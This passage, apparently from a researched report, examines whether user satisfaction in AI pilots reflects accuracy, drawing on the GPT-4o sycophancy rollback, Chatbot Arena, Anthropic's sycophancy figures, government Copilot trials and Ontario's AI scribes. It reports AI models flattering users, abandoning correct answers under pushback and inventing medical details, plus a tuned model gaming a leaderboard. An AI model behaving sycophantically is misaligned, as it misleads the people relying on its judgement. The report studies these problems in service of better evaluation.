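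OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. Willison (2025), a programmer, compared the old and new prompts and found that the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

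OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try models early and comment on them. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help less than it seems, because in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot continued to find it more helpful than other participants found theirs.

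Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH may therefore have won its A/B test against a version that already flattered people, and the complaints may have started only once the flattery became extreme. This would fit the earlier experiments in which ratings fell when researchers made an ordinary chatbot even more sycophantic.

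The A/B test and the public release collected different kinds of evidence, so together they do not establish that users cannot recognise sycophancy, or that they recognise it within hours. The test averaged the reactions of people using ChatGPT for their usual purposes. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a tiny fraction of them could expose the problem by asking joke questions and posting the replies, whatever the average user thought. Neither account reports whether average satisfaction fell after the launch.

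Users of a public product can also compare the replies they get. Someone whose plan ChatGPT calls brilliant cannot easily tell whether the plan deserves the praise, but has good reason to discount it after seeing thousands of others get the same reply about worse plans. A pilot with a few hundred staff would produce the same kind of averages as OpenAI's test, but probably far fewer joke questions and shared screenshots, so its organisers might never notice the flattery that the public noticed within a weekend.

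The episode is good evidence that a test based on approval can favour a more sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that it can favour a less accurate one. HH had been among the best candidates on intelligence tests, and OpenAI has not published accuracy figures for HH and the other candidates or said how strongly users preferred HH. But OpenAI's test was better than most pilots, because OpenAI assigned users at random and compared versions directly.

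In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. They demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In October, the company let users choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

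The people who wanted GPT-4o back were as self-selected as those who had complained about it in April, and they may have missed its warmth more than its tendency to agree with them. Either way, a company that watches daily usage has a reason to listen to them. Some people also like a manner that others find unbearable, and a pilot score can hide that disagreement.

### Public voting on Chatbot Arena

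Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by user approval. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a brand, but nobody checks the answers for accuracy. The operators found that voters favour long and heavily formatted answers, and in 2024 they introduced a correction for both. Some small models with an elaborate style then fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction does not adjust for agreement with the user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user and by 16.3 points when the stakes were high.

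A ranking based on votes also gives developers a reason to build models that appeal to voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. When Chatbot Arena's operators later added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human preferences, and they tightened their rules.

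The two versions were closely related, so much of the difference in rank probably came from their manner of answering, although Meta did not publish enough about them to rule out other causes. Their ranks also do not show which was more accurate. A buyer faces a similar risk if a vendor supplies a specially tuned version for a pilot, or updates the product after the buyer signs the contract.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

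The most detailed figures from a deployed product come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationship advice and 38% for advice about spirituality.

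Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Professional and career questions made up 26% of the advice conversations, and Anthropic did not single them out as a problem. This suggests that obvious sycophancy in a workplace pilot will be uncommon overall but more frequent when users argue.

These figures come from a company assessing its own product, with another Claude model as the grader. People checked only a small sample of the grader's decisions. The figures cover the models in use that spring and exclude factual questions and routine office work.

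Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations in which the user pushed back. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so the training did not depend on whether users liked the answer. In a test that asked models to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new training contributed, because so much else changes between models.

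Replacing human raters with an AI grader does not guarantee less sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had an AI write grading criteria for them. They trained one small model on criteria that emphasised these values and another on criteria that played them down. The first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often, a modest but consistent difference.

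Models have clearly become better at standing by correct answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged a correct answer. In the more recent *Certainty robustness* test, one model hardly ever gave up a correct answer. The two tests used different questions and measures, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. Other models in recent tests still gave in much more often, and the default chatbot in Naveed and Fain's study leaned towards users' stated opinions.

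Tests that start with a blank conversation may also understate the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before a question designed to invite agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. The rate also rose after earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality, even when that person was not the user, and fell slightly after long stretches of impersonal text. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore become more agreeable after a pilot than it was at the start, although the researchers measured single replies and did not follow anyone over time.

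## What do published workplace pilots show?

Published pilots mostly show that staff like their AI assistant and believe it saves them time. They contain little evidence on whether its output was right, because most only asked users for their views. One UK department also marked some of the work blind. People with Copilot did better than colleagues without it on some tasks and worse on others, but the department tested only 11 people.

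### A pilot with blind marking

The Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 Copilot licences for the last three months of 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. For one week in November, licence holders kept a diary of every task they used Copilot for, noting how long it took and how satisfied they were with the output. The department received 300 usable diaries, which described 1,424 tasks.

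Of all respondents, 72% said they were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, and less than 1% said they were dissatisfied. Another 19% skipped the question, so about 89% of those who gave a rating were satisfied. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries, but they were not significantly more satisfied than the randomly selected staff. The missing diaries may matter more, because only 32% of licence holders returned a diary. The department wanted to hear from non-users too, but people who had given up on Copilot had little reason to fill one in.

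Users were satisfied with Copilot 54% of the time when they used it for slides and 57% of the time for scheduling, but at least 74% of the time for every other type of task, including data analysis.

Some of this satisfaction reflected benefits that an accuracy test would miss. Neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one user with a hearing disability could attend meetings without worrying about missing something. Interviewees in legal and policy roles, where exact wording matters, found it less useful.

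When the diary also asked whether users had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% did not know, while most of the rest left the question blank. Users who answered no may have received nothing false or may have failed to notice it. Limited checking could have lowered the detection rate. Users said they spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot on 51% of emails and 48% of meeting summaries, and some interviewees admitted they did not check every output.

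Researchers watched 11 staff carry out fictional tasks in February and March 2025 to test the diary findings. Six staff, three with Copilot and three without, analysed a dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. The other five, three with Copilot and two without, summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email about them. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the work from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

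| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summary of reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

The blind scores mostly match the diaries. Slides did badly on both measures, and summaries and emails did well on both. The exception is data analysis, where diary-keepers were satisfied with at least 74% of tasks and estimated that Copilot saved them an average of two hours per task. But in the observed sessions, people using Copilot scored lower for accuracy and took about four and a half minutes longer than people without it.

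The diary-keepers may still have judged their own results accurately. They chose which tasks to use Copilot for, and those tasks may have suited it better than the test did. The groups were also tiny. If Copilot made no difference and three of the six people received it at random, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that they took the bottom three places. The marking may not have been fully blind either, because some Copilot users added the department's AI disclaimer to their work, and the report does not say whether anyone removed it before marking. The averages are also slightly puzzling, because three whole-number scores cannot average 1.5. The marker either gave half marks or left somebody out.

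The department concluded from the diaries and interviews that Copilot's output was mostly accurate, and it used the observed tasks only as supporting evidence. That was reasonable given the small sample, but Copilot users scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy on two of the four tasks, which was a good reason to test more people.

The analysts treated reported time savings more sceptically, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The department also consulted colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement in productivity.

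### Other government trials

The other large government trials relied on what staff reported. The Government Digital Service ran a cross-government trial in 12 organisations. Among the 7,115 users who answered its survey, average satisfaction was 7.7 out of 10, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot. The estimate of 26 minutes saved a day came from the same survey. One of the trial's stated questions was whether AI tools improve the quality of work, but its evidence came from the survey, usage data, feedback forms and focus groups, so it could show only whether users thought they did. Some users raised concerns about incorrect information.

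The Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions both took part in that trial, so the three UK evaluations are not fully independent of one another.

Satisfaction was higher still at the Department for Work and Pensions, where 95% of users were very or somewhat satisfied. After adjusting for differences such as job role and keenness on AI, the department found that users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than staff without a licence did. This comparison helps separate the effect of Copilot from differences between the people who volunteer for it and other staff. But both groups rated their own work, so an assistant that made people more confident in their work without improving it would produce the same result.

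Some users in that trial called Copilot a "critical friend" that suggested improvements and reassured them about their approach. This is probably the closest the UK evaluations come to addressing sycophancy. Reassurance is helpful when the approach is sound, but the evaluation could not show whether Copilot also reassured people whose approach was wrong.

The timing of the survey may also have raised the scores, because users who hoped to keep Copilot had a reason to review it well. The department ran the survey in February 2025, a month before the licences were due to end, and asked users how interested they were in an extension. Of those who replied, 77% were "extremely interested".

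The department's estimate of 19 minutes saved a day is hard to compare with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial. The 19 minutes appears to be an average over eight kinds of task, not a daily total, since the estimated savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) were both larger.

Staff did notice some of Copilot's weaknesses. Interviewees at the Department for Work and Pensions said it struggled with complex datasets and charts in Excel, and few used it for data analysis. In the cross-government trial, the share of licence holders using Copilot in Excel never rose above 23%, compared with a peak of 71% in Teams, though many staff may rarely need Excel. People who avoid a tool where it is weak encounter fewer of its errors, so their satisfaction scores mostly reflect the tasks it does well. A manager who reads a high score as approval for every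 use will be misled.

Australia's government trialled Copilot in the first half of 2024. FST's *Govt reports on efficiency gains post Microsoft Copilot trial* says 77% of participants were satisfied, 86% hoped to continue using it and 61% said it improved the quality of their work. But two-thirds used it a few times a week or less, and it largely failed to meet participants' high expectations, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. The DTA, which ran the trial, drew its evidence from surveys, interviews, focus groups and existing documents, including six agencies' own evaluations.

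Users will complain about accuracy when they notice problems, so a pilot can produce a lukewarm verdict. By the end of the Australian Treasury's Copilot trial, only about a quarter of participants were using the tool frequently. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports that many blamed its limited capabilities and accuracy. Before the trial, staff had expected Copilot to help with a quarter to half of their weekly work, or more. Afterwards, 59% said it had helped with a quarter at most. The evaluators suggested that unrealistic expectations had contributed to the low use, since some staff were discouraged and gave up.

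Newer surveys still use similar questions. Japan's Digital Agency surveyed officials about Gen-nai, its generative AI service for government staff. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports an average time saving of about 1.83 hours a week, or 22 minutes per working day, close to the UK figure. It also reports that 31.2% of respondents used the service rarely or not at all.

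### Perceived and measured speed

All these estimates of time saved depend on people's ability to judge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* tested that ability in 16 software developers. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

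The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After doing the tasks, they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but it had increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Both the belief and the data behind the measurement came from the developers. They recorded how long they spent on each task, and the researchers calculated the 19% figure by comparing the times for tasks with and without AI. The developers were wrong when they estimated the effect of AI directly, which is also what users do in a pilot survey.

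*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a second METR experiment, which started in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

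Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

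The keenest AI users stayed away from this experiment, so its results understated AI's benefits. A volunteer pilot is biased in the opposite direction, because those users are likely to sign up first.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. Developers who say AI speeds them up are now probably right, but nobody has a reliable measurement to check their estimates of how much. The original trial measured speed and did not test whether developers preferred an assistant that agreed with them.

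More recent self-reports are very favourable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI may lead people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that respondents put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times.

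The same article describes an analysis by CircleCI, whose service automatically tests and builds software. Across 28 million workflows, activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its code fell by 7%. The data cover different people from those METR surveyed and do not isolate the effect of AI, so they do not refute the survey. But they show why an organisation might want to count finished work as well as ask people how productive they feel.

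### Ontario's AI scribes

Measuring accuracy achieves little if the buyer gives it hardly any weight, as happened when Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose which AI scribes to approve. These systems record a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the medical notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a failure in how the agency scored the products. This was not a satisfaction pilot, since the scores did not depend on how much clinicians liked using them.

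Vendors first declared that their systems met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored each vendor out of 530 points. Note accuracy was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, while the vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. Vendors needed 371 points overall, but this second stage set no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still received up to 407 points.

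To score accuracy, medical professionals reviewed the notes that each vendor's system produced from the same two simulated recordings. All 20 approved systems made errors or left something out. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine added things nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The approved vendors still averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

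Two recordings can show that a system makes serious mistakes, but they are too few to measure how often. The counts also don't show whether the scribes were worse than doctors writing their own notes. The test may have made the scribes look better than they were, because the vendors generated the notes without a live demonstration. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

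The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, replying that the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria was appropriate. A mandatory requirement can matter more than any number of points, but vendors passed the mandatory stage based on their own statements. Supply Ontario did promise minimum scores in future AI purchases, but to emphasise security and privacy, not accuracy. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

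The audit also recommended annual third-party assurance reports on vendors. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), an opinion article, calls independent verification the audit's most important recommendation.

A pilot with clinicians might have exposed some of these errors, because doctors have heard the conversation and know which drug they prescribed. But they would still have to read the notes carefully. OntarioMD, which helped with the procurement, had issued guidance telling doctors to review the notes, but nothing required doctors to confirm that they had.

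### No direct comparison

None of these organisations is known to have chosen a sycophantic or overconfident system over a more accurate one. The Copilot trials did not compare Copilot with a rival product, METR compared working with AI to working without it, and Ontario compared many products but not on user satisfaction. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates a second assistant, tried there from December 2024 to March 2025. But very few of the department's Copilot users knew about other AI tools on trial there, and most could not say which tool would suit their role best.

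A brief search found no published workplace pilots that compared two or more systems on both user ratings and accuracy, though companies may have run some privately. Such a comparison is needed to show whether user ratings favored the less accurate system. It is practical, since the UCLA trial mentioned earlier randomly assigned physicians to two competing note-taking tools. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o remains the closest documented case, but it took place on a public product, not in a workplace.

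The published pilots therefore did little to measure accuracy, but none is shown to have selected a sycophantic system. Copilot may have been neither sycophantic nor overconfident in the government trials, and staff may have had good reasons to like it. If it had been either, the evaluators would have had little chance of finding out from satisfaction scores and estimated time savings.

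## When are satisfaction ratings a good guide to quality?

Satisfaction ratings are a good guide to quality when users discover most of a system's errors before rating it and those errors have consequences for them. Some everyday uses of AI come close to meeting both conditions, but teaching and medicine often don't. Evidence from those two fields suggests that their ratings reflect something real, though not always what the organisation wanted to know.

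### The case for asking users

A tool helps only when staff use it, so satisfaction ratings can be a better guide to its value than accuracy tests. Suppose that out of every 100 tasks, staff would use a slow, careful assistant for 20 and a quick one for 70. The careful assistant gets 96% of its answers right and the quick one 90%. If each right answer saves 10 minutes and each wrong one wastes 30, the careful assistant saves 168 minutes and the quick one saves 420. An accuracy test would favour the careful assistant, while a satisfaction survey would probably favour the quick one, which is the better choice here.

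Users also know their own work. Someone who fills in a housing team's forms will know within hours whether an assistant can handle them, which a general benchmark cannot show. Users immediately see many of the faults that make software useless, such as slow replies, answers to the wrong question, or a tool that cannot open the file they need. The detection rate for these faults is close to 100%, and an outside examiner might never think to test for them.

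But errors matter more when people use a system more often. In the example, the quick assistant gives 7 wrong answers and the careful one gives 0.8. If a wrong answer wastes more than about 71 minutes, the careful assistant is the better choice despite its low use. Users can report how often they would use a tool, but they may not know how much time its mistakes waste.

### Four conditions

An error lowers a rating only if the user notices it and holds it against the system. Three conditions help users notice errors, and a fourth gives them a reason to care.

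Satisfaction ratings are a better guide to quality when users can easily check for errors, as they can in a summary of a one-page letter but not in a summary of a 200-page report.

The rater should be an expert, who may spot a wrong figure without looking it up. But expertise is narrow, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time even though they knew their projects well.

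Satisfaction ratings are a better guide to quality when users see the consequences of errors before giving a rating. A user who misses an error can still learn of it when a spreadsheet breaks or a customer complains. Suppose users spot 30% of errors at once, and consequences reveal 40% of the rest before the survey. Users then know about 58% of the errors, which is enough for the accurate System A to beat the agreeable System B in the earlier calculation. If the survey goes out before the consequences arrive, they know about only 30% and B wins, so the date of the survey alone could decide which system the organisation buys.

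Finally, the rater should be the person affected by the assistant's mistakes. Someone who has to fix them will probably rate the assistant lower than someone who passes them on to a colleague.

The first three conditions can partly substitute for one another, since a user may discover an error through any of them. Bearing the consequences cannot replace them, because people can suffer from an error without tracing it to its source.

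Four common tasks meet the conditions to very different degrees. The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Easy to check? | Expert rater? | Consequences before rating? | Rater bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Mostly | Usually | Often within minutes | Partly |
| Email drafting | Yes | Yes | Often within days | Mostly |
| Legal research | Only in part | Varies | Rarely | Partly |
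| Strategy advice | No | Varies | Almost never | Seldom |

Programmers can run automated tests to see quickly whether code passes them, so ratings of a coding assistant should reflect its obvious failures well. The ratings are less informative about security holes and untidy code, which the tests may not cover and which another programmer may have to fix a year later.

Satisfaction ratings are probably a safer guide to quality for email drafting than for the other three uses. The user usually knows the facts, the recipient and the right tone, and can read the whole draft in a minute. Ratings could still mislead if users start sending drafts without reading them.

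In legal research, a lawyer can quickly check whether a cited case exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, and discovering that the assistant missed a more important case takes longer still, because the lawyer has to repeat the search. Nothing in the answer shows that a case is missing, so even an expert may rate an incomplete memo highly. The lawyer may not learn of the error until the other side finds the case, long after the pilot has ended, and the error may harm the client.

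Strategy advice meets almost none of the conditions that make satisfaction ratings a good guide to quality. Results take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened under a different plan. A high rating is therefore evidence that managers liked the advice, but very little evidence that the advice was good.

If most of a pilot's users draft emails, their satisfaction therefore says little about whether the legal team should rely on the same assistant.

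### Teaching evaluations

Universities have long asked students to rate their teachers, who know more about the subject than the students do. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, tested how well these ratings match what students learn, using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, so strong students cannot pick the best teachers. All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams, and each professor marks a particular exam question for every student in the course. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus.

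Professors' ratings correlated positively with their students' results in calculus itself (a rank correlation of 0.36) but negatively with those students' results in the later courses (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for later performance ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught to the exam, which they could see in advance, while more experienced ones gave students a deeper understanding. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

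The students' ratings reflected the result they could see by the end of the course, but not the one that came later. The calculus exam didn't measure the later result either, so replacing a satisfaction survey with a narrow accuracy test would not necessarily solve the problem. The differences between professors were small, with a professor one standard deviation better than average raising students' scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Ratings might be better at identifying a terrible teacher.

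Research on other universities finds a weak link between ratings and learning, or none, rather than a negative one. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) combined 97 studies that each compared several sections of one course. The average correlation between ratings of instructors and students' learning was 0.23. It fell to 0.12 after a correction for small studies, which tend to get published only when they find a large effect. In the studies that controlled for students' prior ability, the corrected correlation was about zero.

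Cohen's influential meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981), found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement. Uttl and colleagues reanalysed its data and got 0.27 after correcting for small studies. Cohen also found that ratings matched achievement better when students knew their final grades before rating their instructors. This fits the condition about consequences, though students may instead have been rewarding teachers for good grades.

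Ratings of an AI assistant should track quality better than teaching evaluations do when users can check the answer. Learning takes effort, and students may resent a teacher who makes them work, while an office worker who asks for a figure just wants the right one. Teaching evaluations are a closer comparison when an organisation hopes that an assistant will improve its staff's judgement, because staff may be less pleased with an assistant that questions their reasoning, even though it may help them more.

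### Patient satisfaction

Bad care harms patients directly, but they often cannot tell whether a diagnosis or prescription was right. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed a national sample of American adults who had rated their care. Four of the five survey questions were about how well doctors communicated. After adjustment for age, health, income and other differences, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The most satisfied quarter also spent about 9% more on health care in the following year.

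One possible explanation closely resembles sycophancy. Patients often ask for drugs or scans that will do them little or no good. Doctors often agree, and patients are more satisfied when their doctors do so. Unnecessary treatment can then cause harm. Fenton and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors can refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied if they take the underlying concern seriously, although this takes longer.

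But the study was observational, so it cannot establish that pleasing patients caused any deaths. Seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues tried to account for this by excluding patients who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, and the association became stronger. Illness not measured in the survey could still explain the association.

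A reanalysis of the same survey data, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, makes the harmful-treatment explanation less convincing. It found the association only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with mortality, perhaps because doctors spend more time with people who are dying. More than half of the respondents moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single survey is an unreliable basis for predicting deaths years later.

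Comparisons between hospitals give more support for using satisfaction ratings as a guide to quality. *The relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) studied 927 hospitals. Patients' overall ratings and their answers on whether they would recommend the hospital, the kind of question used for a Net Promoter Score, correlated with how well the hospital followed recommended medical and surgical practice, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.63. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (2011) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days, even after adjusting for clinical quality.

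*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 30 studies. Seven consistently linked better patient experience with better safety, six found no link, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with better safety. All the studies were of hospital or specialist care, none was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

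There is little evidence from medicine that higher satisfaction usually goes with lower quality. Well-run hospitals probably tend to do many things well, including some that patients can see, such as clear explanations and prompt nursing. The same may be true of AI companies. If so, ratings would help a buyer to avoid bad products, though not necessarily to rank a shortlist of good ones. But a developer can make an assistant more agreeable by changing its instructions, while a hospital can't easily make every patient feel that they are right about everything.

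### Does experience cure the problem?

Experience helps if users learn which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students were told the correct answer after each discussion.

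In the third of the four experiments, which left out the half-right adviser, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it persuaded:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students told the answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
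| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant. Students did not learn to distrust the bad adviser, even after seeing it give four wrong answers in a row. With feedback they did, but a good record could also lead them to trust an adviser too much. Two-thirds of the students then followed the reliable adviser when it made an error.

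At the end of the first two experiments, students rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life. Students who had received feedback gave 4.1 to the adviser that began with four right answers, 3.9 to the one that had been right half the time, and 2.5 to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the scores were 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9, and the differences were not significant. Even with feedback, students rated a reliable adviser only slightly higher than one that did no better than chance.

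Students without feedback had some sense that something was wrong, but they still followed the advice. When asked how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave the reliable adviser 3.0 and each of the other two 4.0, a significant difference.

Knowledge gave students some protection against wrong advice. In the first discussion, before the adviser had any record, students always discussed a question they felt confident about. Across the first two experiments, when the adviser disagreed, it persuaded 84% of students if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, being right gave the adviser no such advantage. This supports the condition about expert raters, although the adviser, when wrong, still talked more than half of students out of a correct answer. Of the persuasive strategies Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most strongly associated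 with success.

These advisers were told to argue for a set answer, which ordinary assistants are not, and the conversations were short. But the task was easier than a pilot in one respect, because the advisers were either always right or always wrong. Suppose a user tries 20 tasks on a system with a 10% error rate and 20 on one with a 16% error rate, and learns whether each answer was right. The better system will make fewer errors about 63% of the time, the two will tie about 16% of the time, and the worse one will look better about 21% of the time. Pooling many users' experience would solve this only if they all find out about the errors.

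There is little longer-term evidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to check its work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that most studies of trust in language models use set tasks or controlled experiments, which may not show how trust develops in everyday use.

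People can also overreact to the errors they discover. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied less on a system after seeing it make mistakes, and adds that the reaction depends on how people learn of the error. Users could therefore come to trust an assistant that openly corrects itself less than one that makes more errors but never admits them.

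Even when users learn to distrust a system, the organisation may not replace it. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o when users complained, but an office may have no replacement ready, and its staff may work around a fault without telling whoever manages the contract. A legal team could know by the sixth month that its assistant misses important cases, while managers still use a survey from the sixth week to decide whether to renew the contract.

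## How can a pilot test accuracy, resistance to pressure and calibration?

A pilot can test accuracy, resistance to pressure and calibration by giving each assistant questions the organisation already knows the answers to, disputing some of its answers, and comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. Organisers can also plant errors in an assistant's output to learn how many mistakes their staff catch. None of these tests depends on whether anyone likes the assistant, so the results provide evidence separate from user ratings. Most of the work is in writing the answer key and marking the answers.

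### Tasks with known answers

The best source of test questions is usually the organisation's own files, such as closed cases, old queries and finished reports whose conclusions someone has since confirmed. The model is unlikely to have seen these answers in training. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which proposes a system for testing AI in large firms, recommends that the firm's own experts write the reference answers and that managers set the pass marks before seeing any results. It also recommends adding a few questions that the documents cannot answer and reporting those results separately.

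A pilot's test questions should resemble the work staff will do. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Singapore's government technology agency built to help teams write such tests. Its first version produced equal numbers of ordinary and unusual requests, and the people trying it found that too many were unlike anything their users would ask.

Markers then score the answers blind. Beforehand, someone removes product names and distinctive formatting, shuffles the answers, and ideally mixes in some human work. Ali and colleagues recommend at least two markers per task and a third to settle disagreements. If the markers' agreement, corrected for chance, falls below 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, they would rewrite the marking guide before drawing any conclusion about the assistant.

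A pilot at a global bank tested parts of this system. While writing the rules for one test, the team found that the original plan had the model grade its own output for invented facts. The pilot also fell short of the proposed standard because the markers were not always blind and nobody recorded the sample sizes.

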